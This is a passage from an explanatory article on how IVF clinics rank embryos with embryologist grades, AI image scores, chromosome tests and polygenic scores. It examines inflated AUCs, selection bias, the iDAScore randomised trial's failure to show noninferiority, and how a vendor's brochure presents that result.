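# Communicating uncertainty honestly when AI systems rank embryos for selection

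## What are embryos ranked on, and what does each score predict?

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory fertilises eggs outside the body and a clinician transfers a resulting embryo to the uterus. A cycle often yields more than one embryo, and clinics now mostly transfer them one at a time, so someone has to choose which to transfer first. For decades, embryologists chose by examining the embryos under a microscope. Patients today may also receive a score from image-analysis software, a chromosome test, and a forecast of the future child's risk of diabetes or heart disease, or of the child's intelligence. These assessments use different measurements and predict different things, and they can produce conflicting rankings of the same embryos.

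### One treatment cycle

A cycle begins with hormone injections, usually for about ten days, which make the ovaries ripen many eggs instead of the usual one. A doctor then collects the eggs with a needle while the patient is sedated. Most patients under 38 will have around 7 to 14 eggs collected, according to *Egg freezing a factsheet* from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics. The laboratory adds sperm, or injects a single sperm into each egg, and keeps the fertilised eggs in an incubator. Those that keep developing become blastocysts after five or six days. A blastocyst is a hollow ball of roughly a hundred cells, with an inner cell mass that can become the fetus and an outer layer, the trophectoderm, that becomes the placenta. If the patient wants genetic testing, an embryologist takes a biopsy of a few trophectoderm cells and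 freezes the blastocyst until the results arrive.

Eggs and embryos are lost at every step. *The reproductive potential of vitrified-warmed euploid embryos declines following repeated uterine transfers* followed 581 couples who planned to have their embryos' chromosomes tested; the patients' mean age was 33. On average, doctors collected 13.4 eggs, of which about ten were mature and between seven and eight fertilised, and embryologists biopsied 4.1 blastocysts. That last average overstates the typical result, because only 387 of the couples had any blastocyst to biopsy. Across all 581 couples, the 1,641 biopsied blastocysts average 2.8 per couple. About half of them, 815, were euploid, meaning they had the normal number of chromosomes.

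Embryo numbers fall with age. Among 1,464 patients with a mean age of 39, *Validation of ART Calculator for Predicting the Number of Metaphase II Oocytes* reported 6.7 mature eggs, 2.1 blastocysts and 0.9 euploid blastocysts per patient. Egg donors, by contrast, are generally young, and *Analysis of Surplus Cryopreserved Blastocysts in Fresh Donor Oocyte Cycles* found that recipients who had a baby from a fresh donor cycle still had a median of six blastocysts left over.

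Few embryos are lost to freezing itself. *The impact of post thaw embryo culture (extended culture)* estimates that 90–96% survive warming. The large remaining loss comes after transfer. In Britain, 30% of transferred embryos led to a birth in 2024, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), ranging from 38% for patients aged 18–34 to 8% for those aged 43–44. (The figures are preliminary and leave out cycles with genetic testing.) The embryo cohort, meaning the embryos one patient or couple has from a cycle, is therefore usually small. Many patients have only one embryo or none, so ranking cannot help them.

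### Four ways to put embryos in order

The embryologist's grade is the oldest and cheapest score. Most laboratories use some version of a scheme that David Gardner and William Schoolcraft published in 1999, which gives a number for how far the blastocyst has expanded, a letter from A to C for the inner cell mass, and another for the trophectoderm. A fully expanded blastocyst with many tightly packed cells in both parts might get 4AA. The scheme is coarse. In the clinic that *Effect of Age and Embryo Morphology on Live Birth Rate* describes, 49.6% of the blastocysts studied received the letters BB. Two blastocysts drawn at random from that clinic's distribution would share both letters about 30% of the time, and in those cases the embryologist would need some other reason to prefer one.

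AI embryo grading is meant to provide a finer scale. Developers collect photographs or time-lapse videos of embryos that clinics have already transferred, and label each with an outcome from the patient's record, typically whether an ultrasound scan later found a fetal heartbeat. Only transferred embryos have a true label, since nobody knows what would have become of the rest. The developers feed the images to a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which turns each image into a single output. Training adjusts those numbers over many passes so that the output rises for embryos that implanted and falls for those that did not. The developers then test the network on transfers it has not seen. The output may be a score on an arbitrary scale, so 8 out of 10 need not mean an 80% chance of any outcome. Vitrolife's iDAScore, Presagen's Life Whisperer and Fairtility's CHLOE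 are among the better-known products. Clinics buy the software and decide whether to show patients the score.

Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) counts the chromosomes in the biopsied cells. A laboratory reports each embryo as euploid, aneuploid (one or more chromosomes too many or too few), mosaic (a mixture of normal and abnormal cells) or uninformative. These categories group embryos but don't rank them within a group. The result is relevant to implantation, miscarriage and conditions such as Down syndrome, and it depends strongly on maternal age. *Why have four decades of research into decreased ovarian reserve (DOR) failed* summarises a study of 12,298 embryos by Irani and colleagues, in which the euploid share fell from 55.4% in women under 35 to 8.5% in women over 42. Clinics in the United States use PGT-A in about 60% of cycles, according to *ImputePGTA*, a post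 by Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening.

A polygenic score uses the same few cells but predicts outcomes for the child, and later the adult, whom the embryo might become. Polygenic embryo screening (also called PGT-P) compares embryos on these scores. Tests for single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis look for a known fault that can determine whether a child will have the disease. Most common diseases instead depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, plus environment and luck.

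### How a polygenic score is built

The raw material is a genome-wide association study. Researchers take DNA and health records from a large number of people, often hundreds of thousands, and go through the positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position they estimate how much more of a trait, or how much more of a disease, goes with each extra copy of a variant. That estimate becomes the variant's weight, β. A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant, x, and the score is the weighted sum:

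score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

According to Porneso (2026) in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, each copy of a height variant is associated with a height difference of 0.1 to 1 millimetre. If three variants have weights of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2 millimetres per copy, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 millimetres. Real scores add up thousands or millions of such terms, after a correction for neighbouring variants, which tend to be inherited together and would otherwise be counted twice. The weights measure correlations, and Porneso points out that almost all the variants lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

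To compute the sum for an embryo, a company has to read its genome from a handful of cells. Genomic Prediction measures about 1.7 million positions and infers others. Orchid copies the DNA many times over and sequences the whole genome. Herasight can do that too, but it also has a method for embryos that have had only PGT-A. PGT-A reads each position 0.002–0.004 times on average, compared with about 30 times in a good adult genome. Herasight therefore sequences both parents thoroughly and uses the embryo's DNA fragments to work out which stretches came from which parental chromosome. It estimates that this method loses 5–10% of the benefit of screening. It also compared the scores of reconstructed embryo genomes with those of the children later born. Only two of the embryos had the sparse data the method is mainly meant for, and their scores were off by 0.16 standard deviations on average.

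Polygenic scores are statistical models, usually a form of regression, though companies often market them as AI. In October 2025 the New York company Nucleus Genomics released Origin, a family of nine predictors, and presented it as the work of an "AI genomics research arm" and as the "First Open-Weight AI Models for IVF and Genetic Optimization". The term "open-weight" comes from language models. In a polygenic score the weights are the βs in the sum above, and academic groups have published theirs for years.

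Because a report may list dozens of conditions, some companies also combine the risks into one score. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026), a prospective father's account of his own embryos, describes an "embryo health score" that adds up the predicted risks, each weighted by the years of healthy life the disease takes away. The weights reflect a judgement about which diseases matter most, and parents may not share it. Heart disease counts heavily in the score, but a boy born in 2027 is unlikely to have heart trouble before middle age, and Metacelsus expects treatment to be very different by 2072.

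That delay separates the rankings as much as their inputs do.

| Ranking | What goes in | What comes out | What it is meant to predict | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryologist's grade | Appearance under the microscope | A number and two letters, such as 4AB | Implantation and birth | Weeks for pregnancy, nine months for birth |
| AI image score | Photographs or time-lapse video | A number, sometimes a probability | Usually pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat | Weeks |
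| PGT-A | A few trophectoderm cells | Euploid, aneuploid, mosaic or uninformative | Implantation, miscarriage, chromosomal conditions | Weeks to months |
| Polygenic score | The embryo's DNA, often with the parents' | A lifetime risk or predicted trait value | Disease, height, intelligence and so on | Years for childhood disease, decades for heart disease or Alzheimer's |

A clinic could in principle notice within a year that its image score works poorly. The children that polygenic screening companies helped to select have not yet grown old, so all evidence on late-life disease comes from adults who were not selected as embryos. A polygenic ranking is also meant to change which child is born, whereas an image score mainly affects how soon a pregnancy comes if the embryos are frozen and the patient is willing to continue, because an embryo with a low score may still be transferred later.

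### Who sells polygenic screening

Four American companies account for most of the market: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo and delivers chromosomal, single-gene and polygenic results together within one to two weeks. Herasight's standard package costs $50,000 regardless of the number of embryos, and a version without intelligence, height or ADHD starts at $20,000 for ten embryos. Those prices come from *The practical guide to superbabies*, a 2026 buyer's guide that calls Genomic Prediction the cheapest of the four by far; its author works for Herasight and owns some Genomic Prediction stock. Nucleus launched its embryo product at $5,999 in June 2025 (Scientific American, *The Myth of the Designer Baby*) and by December was charging $8,999 for up to 20 embryos (Coast FM, *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be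 parents' babies*, 2025). A couple with four blastocysts would pay about $10,000 at Orchid, $9,000 at Nucleus and between $20,000 and $50,000 at Herasight, on top of the IVF itself, which the buyer's guide puts at $14,000–$40,000 a round.

The companies also differ in which traits they score. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid calculates only health risks, whereas Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus also covers eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. The business is still small. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born as a result. It may grow, since Nucleus Genomics (2026) announced joint ventures in March with Indira IVF, India's largest IVF provider, and with a large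 fertility group in the Middle East.

These products work best with more embryos than a typical cohort contains, which makes them a poor fit for many infertile couples. Porneso puts the ideal minimum at five embryos and thinks the method better suits people who can produce ten or more.

### What "accurate" can mean

Sellers and researchers describe the quality of a score with several different statistics, and a good figure on one says little about the others.

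Discrimination, usually given as the AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A model with an AUC of 0.70 scores the success higher in 70 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 for random guessing.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome happens. If it gives each of 200 embryos a 40% chance of implanting, about 80 should implant, and if only 60 do, the model is overconfident. A clinic that told every patient "30%" could be perfectly calibrated on average, but its estimates would not help it choose which embryo to transfer.

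Variance explained (R²) measures how well a score predicts traits that vary by degree. It is the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for, and Porneso gives 10% as the average. Height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres among people of the same sex, and a score with an R² of 10% reduces the typical spread around the prediction only to about 6.6 centimetres. A low R² can mean that genes matter little for the trait, or that the score so far misses most of the relevant genes.

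A person either has a disease or does not, so geneticists model disease risk using an unobserved scale called liability. They assume that liability follows a normal distribution and that everyone above a threshold has the disease. If 10% of people get a disease, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering a group's average liability by 0.3 standard deviations, with the spread unchanged, would cut its risk to about 5.7%.

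All of these figures usually come from groups of unrelated people, but predicting across patients is a different task from ranking one patient's embryos. Suppose that half of a clinic's transfers are in patients aged 18–34 and half in patients aged 43–44, with the British birth rates of 38% and 8%. A model that used only the patient's age would reach an AUC of about 0.71, yet it would give every embryo in a patient's cohort the same score, so it could not rank them. An image network could get a good part of its accuracy in the same way if embryos from older patients look different on average. Polygenic scores have a similar problem, since strangers differ in ancestry and upbringing as well as in the variants being scored, while embryos from the same two parents share their ancestry and would mostly grow up in the same home.

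## How well can AI tell apart the embryos of one patient?

*Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) reports two AUCs, 0.95 and 0.67, for the first version of iDAScore, time-lapse software that most of the researchers helped to build at Vitrolife. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the researchers counted different embryos as failures. Only the test that gave 0.67 comes close to the choice a patient faces.

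### Discarded embryos make an easy test

The data covered 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. The clinics had transferred 14,644 of them, and 4,337 of those led to a fetal heartbeat. Embryologists had discarded the other 101,188, nearly all on their own judgement and 1,610 because of an abnormal chromosome count. The researchers labelled every discarded embryo a failure and set aside a random 15% of all the embryos for testing. The AUC was 0.95 on all 17,249 test embryos, but 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.64–0.69) on the 2,212 transferred ones, whose outcomes were known.

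If about 30% of the transferred test embryos succeeded, as in the full data, then roughly nine in ten of the "failures" were discarded embryos. For the overall figure to reach 0.95, the software must have scored successful embryos above discarded ones about 98% of the time. That is much easier than telling apart two embryos that both looked good enough to transfer. The comparison is also partly circular, because a network can do well by reproducing the embryologist's decision to discard.

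In the same study, adding discarded embryos to the training data improved one ability but not the other. The AUC on all embryos rose from 0.91 to 0.95, while the AUC on transferred embryos stayed at 0.69.

Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, make a reasonable case that software meant to sort a whole cohort without an embryologist must be shown to work on the whole cohort. Kragh also worked on the iDAScore study. The 0.95 may well matter to a laboratory that wants to save staff time, but it doesn't help a patient choose among three good blastocysts, because the poor embryos have already been ruled out.

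The more discarded embryos a test set contains, the more they inflate the AUC. *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* (2025) evaluated a model from the Israeli company AIVF on 1,708 embryos, of which clinics had transferred 1,070. With far fewer discards, which are easy to identify as failures, the AUC on all embryos was only 0.76. On transferred embryos with a known outcome, it was 0.63, not far below iDAScore's 0.67. Comparing the headline figures, 0.95 for iDAScore and 0.76 for AIVF's model, would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two products.

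### Telling patients apart instead of embryos

Even without the discards, test sets have a second problem because they pool embryos from many patients. As the previous section showed, a model that used only British patients' ages would reach an AUC of about 0.71. In a slightly more extreme example, we can follow every pair.

Take 200 embryos. Half come from patients whose embryos each have a 60% chance of success, and half from patients whose embryos each have a 15% chance. The first group produces 60 successes and 40 failures, and the second produces 15 successes and 85 failures. Now suppose a model knows only which group a patient belongs to. It gives every embryo in the first group the same high score and every embryo in the second the same low one. The 75 successes and 125 failures can form 9,375 pairs:

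- In 5,100 pairs (60 × 85) the success comes from the first group and the failure from the second, so the model is right.
- In 600 pairs (15 × 40) it is the other way round, and the model is wrong.
- In the remaining 3,675 pairs both embryos come from the same group and tie, which counts as half right.

AUC = (5,100 + 3,675 ÷ 2) ÷ 9,375 = 0.74

This model beats iDAScore's 0.67, yet it gives all of a patient's embryos the same score. Compare it with a second model that has no information about the patient but scores the success above the failure in 60% of pairs, whichever groups the embryos come from. Its AUC is 0.60. A clinic that bought on AUC would take the first model, although only the second could help anyone choose an embryo. Combining the two, with the second model used only to break ties within a group, would lift the AUC from 0.74 to just 0.78. (Polygenic scores lose accuracy among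 siblings for a related reason.)

Some published models use patient data. *Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection* (Zhu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.89 for pregnancy, from 300 cycles at one Chinese hospital. The model's candidate inputs included an AI embryo score and the mother's age, body mass index and level of anti-Müllerian hormone, which reflects how many eggs remain. *Predicting implantation by using dual AI system incorporating three‐dimensional blastocyst image* (Miyagi, Habara and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUC of 0.77 using images and measures such as maternal age. These models may help tell a patient how likely a transfer is to work. But age and hormone levels are the same for every embryo in her cohort, so the AUCs are weak evidence of how well the models would rank those embryos.

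Kragh and Karstoft (2021) wrote that adding age can raise a model's AUC without improving its ranking of embryos within a cohort. Erlich, Saravelos and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Decoupling Implantation Prediction and Embryo Ranking in Machine Learning*, that clinical data improved the prediction of implantation but made the ranking of embryos worse.

Age is the same for all of a patient's embryos, so a model that simply added points for age couldn't change their order. But a neural network can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, and if age accounts for many failures, the network may learn less from the image. Erlich and colleagues also blame the labels, because a transfer can fail due to a poor embryo or the patient's circumstances, and the record usually doesn't show which. Training on these labels teaches the network to give lower scores to the appearance of some sound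 embryos. They recommend using one model to rank embryos on their visual properties and another to predict implantation.

Leaving age out of the inputs doesn't entirely remove its influence, since in the AIVF study the average image score fell as the age of the egg rose. Still, age seems to explain little of iDAScore's result. When Berntsen and colleagues split the transferred embryos into four age bands, the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, close to the overall 0.67. Patients of the same age also differ in sperm quality, the state of the uterus and the clinic they attend, and splitting by age doesn't correct for those differences.

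### Outcomes exist only for embryos somebody chose

The ideal test would be to transfer all of one patient's embryos, one after another, and record which ones succeeded. Few patients provide such data, because embryologists discard some embryos and patients who have the children they want leave others in the freezer. Researchers therefore know the outcome only for transferred embryos, which were usually picked because they looked good.

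This selection makes comparisons between AI and embryologists unfair, as Kragh and Karstoft showed with a simulation. They generated 1,000 simulated embryos, 400 of which would succeed, and two equally good scoring methods, each with an AUC of 0.76. The first method stood in for the embryologist, and every embryo it scored above 0.5 was transferred. When they measured both methods on the transferred embryos alone, the first method's AUC fell to 0.59, while the second's was still 0.74.

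The embryos that the first method rated poorly had already been excluded, so it was tested only on those it rated highly. The second method's scores correlated only weakly with the first's (0.25), so they still varied widely among the remaining embryos. A researcher with data on only the transferred embryos would have concluded that the second method was better. When the correlation was 0.95, the second method's AUC dropped to 0.61 and its apparent lead almost vanished. Eight of the 13 studies that Kragh and Karstoft reviewed compared AI with embryologists on past transfers without mentioning this bias, including an early version of the iDAScore paper.

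Embryos selected for transfer are a more uniform group than all the usable blastocysts in a cohort, so they may be harder to tell apart. The 0.67 could therefore be too low for the choice a patient has, although differences between patients bias it upward.

Kragh and Karstoft recommend dividing the data by patient, so that sibling embryos don't end up in both the training and the test data. Berntsen and colleagues divided theirs by embryo, but a separate check suggests that this did not distort the result much. They retrained the model 12 times, each time leaving out one clinic, and the AUCs at the omitted clinics ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. Kragh and Karstoft also warn against plain "accuracy", the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, because if 30% of transfers succeed, a model that predicts failure every time is 70% accurate.

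### Asking embryologists and AI to pick from pairs

The most direct recent comparison is *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026). It tested EMBRYOAID, a model that scores a single photograph of a day-5 blastocyst from 0 to 10. Several of the researchers work for MIM Fertility, which developed the model. They paired photographs of 3,362 embryos from six clinics in Europe, Latin America and Asia, making 1,681 pairs. Every embryo had been transferred alone, and each pair contained one that had succeeded and one that had not. Success meant a positive pregnancy blood test in 1,237 pairs and a live birth in the other 444.

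Twenty embryologists, with between 2 and 37 years of experience, reviewed all the pairs online and chose the embryo they thought had succeeded. The software's choice was the embryo it scored higher, and it was right in 70.1% of pairs. The embryologists ranged from 64.2% to 68.9%, with an average of about 67.6%, and experience made no clear difference. The majority vote of all twenty was right in 69.5% of pairs, and chance could easily explain the gap between that and the software's result. In the live-birth pairs, the software was right 67.6% of the time and the embryologists between 60.4% and 67.4%.

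This resembles the choice between a patient's own two embryos, but the researchers matched the pairs only by clinic. The two embryos could come from different patients, and the researchers describe no matching by age, so an embryo from a 28-year-old could be paired with one from a 40-year-old. Wygocki and colleagues explain that the percentage of correct pairs estimates the ordinary AUC, which they put at 0.70. Matching by clinic removes differences between clinics but leaves those between patients, which may have been modest, since the patients' average age was 33 with a standard deviation of about four years.

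The software's lead of 2.5 percentage points over the average embryologist is about 40 pairs out of 1,681. Embryologists had originally chosen all these embryos for transfer, so the bias shown in Kragh and Karstoft's simulation favours the software and could account for some or all of its lead. The embryologists also had only one photograph of each embryo and no information about how it had developed. Still, software that instantly matches the combined judgement of twenty embryologists is useful to a busy laboratory. The software agreed with individual embryologists 81.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, which suggests that it relies on much the same visual signs.

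### Recent AUCs for transferred embryos

Independent tests are rarer than developers' own. *External validation of a fully automated evaluation tool* (Bori, Toschi and colleagues, 2024) applied the second version of iDAScore to past treatments at a large clinic in Valencia that had no part in building it, with outcomes for 10,054 transferred embryos. Vitrolife's own test of that version, *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023), used data from 22 clinics.

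| Study | Information used | Outcome | AUC on transferred embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lassen and colleagues | Time-lapse video | Implantation | 0.62–0.71, depending on the day of transfer |
| Bori and colleagues, donor eggs | Video score and treatment details | Live birth | 0.64 |
| Bori and colleagues, PGT-A cycles | Video score and treatment details | Live birth | 0.56 |
| *Application of a methodological framework* | Images from time-lapse video | Fetal heartbeat | 0.63 |
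| Wygocki and colleagues | One photograph | Pregnancy test or live birth | 0.70 |
| Zhu and colleagues | AI score, age, hormones and other patient data | Clinical pregnancy | 0.89 |

The image-only results from 2025 and 2026 lie between 0.63 and 0.70, no higher than the range Vitrolife published in 2023. The 0.89 result isn't directly comparable because that model also used patient data. The models predict different outcomes too. *EmbryoProfiler* (Knittel, Warchol and colleagues, 2026) reports that few models are designed to predict live birth, because it also depends on factors such as the mother's age.

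The egg donors were young, 25 on average, and Bori and colleagues reported no significant effect of their age on the outcome. Recognising older eggs could therefore have added little to the AUC of 0.64, which makes it better evidence about embryos than a similar figure from patients of all ages. But the 0.64 comes from a statistical model that also included details such as whether the transfer was fresh or frozen, so the video score alone might do slightly worse. The same analysis with the embryologists' grades in place of the software's score gave 0.63.

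In PGT-A cycles, the software's AUC was only 0.56, and the embryologists' grades reached 0.59. Image scores may work partly by picking up signs of abnormal chromosomes. If so, they would be less useful once PGT-A has removed the embryos known to be aneuploid. Bori and colleagues suggest another cause. The laboratory had used a laser to open the outer shell of these embryos on day 3, and the software had not been trained on embryos treated this way.

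### Evidence from siblings

Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, argue that the clinically relevant question is which embryo in a cohort to transfer first, and that AUCs from different studies are a poor guide to that choice. Very few studies have directly measured how well AI ranks embryos within a cohort.

Bori and colleagues found that 57.4% of transferred embryos implanted when they had the highest iDAScore in their cohort, versus 50.0% when they did not. But this compares different patients, and it includes frozen transfers, where the clinic may have transferred a lower-scored embryo because a higher-scored one had already failed. Among patients with several good-quality embryos to choose from, the rates were 63.7% and 60.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

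*Artificial intelligence-powered assisted ranking of sibling embryos* (2024) reports a much larger benefit from software called EMBRYOLY, studied at 11 centres in France, Spain and Morocco. Among patients who had had more than one single-blastocyst transfer, the first transfer had led to pregnancy in 19.8% of cases. The researchers calculated that this rate would have been 44.1% if the embryos had been transferred in EMBRYOLY's order. But patients who conceive at the first attempt often don't return for another, so this group consists largely of people for whom the embryologist's first choice failed. If a patient's first embryo failed and her second succeeded, a random order would put the successful one first half of the time. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even with random ranking, so a fair test would compare EMBRYOLY's ranking with a random ordering of the same embryos.

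Chromosome tests avoid this problem because the laboratory tests all of a patient's biopsied embryos, whatever their rank. Cimadomo and Fiorentino (2026), in *AI-based embryo ranking can match or improve traditional assessments*, studied 279 cycles from one centre, each with at least three blastocysts, including at least one euploid and one aneuploid. They counted how often each method ranked a euploid embryo first. This happened in 44% of cycles with random choice, 58% with the embryologist's grade, and 62% and 68% with two versions of a commercial AI model.

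This comparison is within cohorts, and the newer AI model did better than the grade by ten percentage points. But it still ranked an aneuploid embryo first in nearly a third of cycles, although a euploid sibling was available every time. The outcome is chromosome status, which only partly predicts pregnancy. Patients who pay for PGT-A will know that status without an image score, so the result matters mainly to patients who don't have the test.

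A rough calculation shows how much these accuracies could matter for one patient. Suppose she has two blastocysts, each with an independent 40% chance of leading to a pregnancy. There is a 16% chance that both would succeed and a 36% chance that neither would, so the order affects the first transfer only in the remaining 48% of cases, when exactly one would succeed. If the accuracies in the paired study held for siblings, an average embryologist would pick the right one in 67.6% of those cases, and the first transfer would succeed 16% + 48% × 0.676 = 48.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% using the software. Choosing at random would give 40%, so most of the benefit comes from ranking the embryos competently by either method, and only a randomised trial could show whether the software's extra 1.2 points are real.

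## Does choosing embryos with AI raise pregnancy or birth rates?

By 2021 some clinics had begun using AI to choose embryos, although nobody had published a randomised trial of it. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, argued that this was premature. They noted that including discarded embryos had inflated some published AUCs. They also warned that even promising treatments can do more harm than good, and that the fertility industry was notorious for aggressively marketing unproven extras. They wanted randomised trials comparing AI with the best current methods, and they wanted negative results published too. One such trial was already recruiting patients.

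### The iDAScore trial

Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, enrolled 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between January 2020 and September 2022. The patients were under 42 and had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. An embryologist first graded the embryos and recorded which one to transfer, using the same written order of priority at every clinic. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to a group. In the control group, the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice. In the other group, iDAScore scored the time-lapse videos and the clinic transferred the embryo with the highest score. Neither the patient nor the treating doctor knew which method was used.

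The main outcome was clinical pregnancy, meaning a fetal heartbeat on an ultrasound scan, after the first transfer.

| After the first transfer | iDAScore | Embryologist | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) | −3.9 (−9.9 to 2.2) |
| Clinical pregnancy, fresh transfers | 154 of 320 (48.1%) | 157 of 353 (44.5%) | about +4 |
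| Clinical pregnancy, frozen transfers | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | 100 of 163 (61.3%) | about −12 |

(The live-birth difference is the published one, although the counts give −3.8.)

The software did slightly better than the embryologists in fresh transfers and much worse in frozen ones, a contrast that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.022). Patients whose embryos were all frozen had more blastocysts to choose from, an average of seven compared with about four. Illingworth and colleagues speculate that iDAScore may favour embryos that cope less well with freezing and thawing, but they accept that the result may be due to chance. The 61.3% in the control group is remarkably high, and when researchers examine several subgroups, one will often show an unusual result by chance.

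Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore and the incubators used in the trial, paid for the study. Its employees helped design the trial and write the paper, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data. The funding is less of a concern because the result did not favour the product.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as good as"

The researchers designed a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less effective than the old one. Such a trial makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as speed. It works in three steps:

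1. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. Here it was 5 percentage points, or five fewer pregnancies per 100 first transfers.
2. After the trial, they calculate the difference between the groups and its 95% interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.
3. They look at the unfavourable end of the interval. If it lies within the margin, the new method counts as noninferior.

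The unfavourable end of the interval was −7.7, beyond the margin of −5, so the trial did not show noninferiority. It didn't show that the software was worse either, since the interval also includes zero and a benefit of up to 4.3 points. Dirican (2026) writes in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* that the AI group "was not inferior either", but the trial did not establish that.

The difference was also not statistically significant (P = 0.62), but this does not show that the two methods are equally good. A small enough trial will almost always find no significant difference. If 7 of 20 patients became pregnant with one method and 10 of 20 with another, the gap would be 15 percentage points and still not significant. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the methods were equal. To show that they are nearly equal, a trial has to rule out differences large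 enough to matter, and this one could not rule out a loss of seven pregnancies per 100 transfers.

This outcome was likely because the researchers chose the trial's size expecting iDAScore to raise the pregnancy rate by at least 5 percentage points. On that assumption, they needed 494 patients per group. If they had assumed equal performance, the same formula would have given about 1,900. With the 533 per group they had, the confidence interval extended about 6 points either side of the result, so iDAScore had to beat the embryologists by about one point to count as no worse.

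Illingworth and colleagues attribute the trial's lack of power to the control group's pregnancy rate, which was 48.2% rather than the 35.4% they expected. The higher rate explains little, because even at the expected rate the confidence interval would have extended 5.7 points either side of the estimate. They estimate that showing noninferiority would take about 7,800 patients if the true difference were −1.7 points. Showing that software is better could take far more. If its advantage is 1.2 points, as in the rough calculation at the end of the previous section, a trial would need about 54,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

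### Only disagreements can make a difference

These numbers are so large partly because the two methods usually choose the same embryo. In the iDAScore group, the software and the embryologist agreed for 344 of the 523 patients with a recorded comparison (65.8%). When they agree, it makes no difference which method the clinic follows.

Any true difference between the groups must therefore come from the other 34.2% of patients, for whom the methods disagreed. The researchers didn't run iDAScore in the control group, but if agreement was similar there, the overall deficit of 1.7 points means a deficit of about 5 points among these patients (1.7 ÷ 0.342). By the same calculation, software could have met the trial's 5-point margin even if its choice was nearly 15 points less likely to succeed than the embryologist's when the two disagreed. The interval among these patients runs from about −23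 to +13, so the trial provides very little evidence about whose choice to follow in those cases.

The trial would have been more informative if the clinics had run both methods for every patient and randomised only those for whom the choices differed, about 365 of the 1,066. The other patients add chance variation to both groups but no information about which method is better. Leaving them out would have cut the uncertainty in the overall difference from 6 percentage points either side to about 3.5, with a third as many patients to follow up. According to the paper, iDAScore scored embryos only in its own group, although a member of the trial team, writing for the public on Medical Xpress (2024), gave the impression that both methods had chosen an embryo for every patient.

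### "Similar" rates, and the case for the software

Illingworth and colleagues concluded that they were "not able to demonstrate noninferiority". Vitrolife's brochure on the trial, *Revealing the potential* (2024), instead advertises "similar clinical pregnancy and live birth rates" and evaluation ten times faster. Its subtitle calls the study a noninferiority trial, but it never mentions that the trial failed to show noninferiority.

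"Similar" is a fair description of 46.5% and 48.2%, and the researchers call the pregnancy rates clinically similar. But a patient or clinic manager reading the brochure would probably conclude that the trial showed the software to be as good as an embryologist. The paper's wording leaves open the possibility that the software lowers the pregnancy rate by more than the researchers had decided in advance was acceptable. The phrase "virtually no difference" on Medical Xpress, like the brochure, describes the observed result and leaves out the uncertainty.

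Two of the brochure's quotations go further. Jørgen Berntsen of Vitrolife writes that the software saves time "without compromising clinical outcomes", which is close to what the trial failed to establish. Christos Venetis, one of the lead researchers, mentions "potentially shortening the time to achieve a pregnancy", which the trial did not measure.

The claim that AI makes selection faster has better support. Staff at three laboratories timed embryo selection for 38 patients with and without iDAScore, from opening the file to choosing an embryo. The average was 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds without it. That saves about three minutes per patient, or 52 hours a year for a clinic with 1,000 cycles. These savings don't account for the cost of the software and the time-lapse incubators it depends on.

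Vitrolife also argues that software makes embryo selection more consistent. Dirican describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo in 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of them. Software applies the same rule at every clinic and at any time of day. The rule may still be wrong, but consistency may help clinics whose grading is erratic. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that the control group's high pregnancy rate may partly reflect the shared grading scheme, although patients in trials often do well for other reasons. If the scheme did help, the software was compared with better grading than many ordinary laboratories have. Clinics could then also get some of the benefit from a written protocol, without buying software.

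Berntsen also points out that the company has since improved on the version tested in the trial. Developers can nearly always say this, because trials take years. The second version's AUCs of 0.62–0.71 on past transfers give little reason to expect a very different result.

### A trial that met its target

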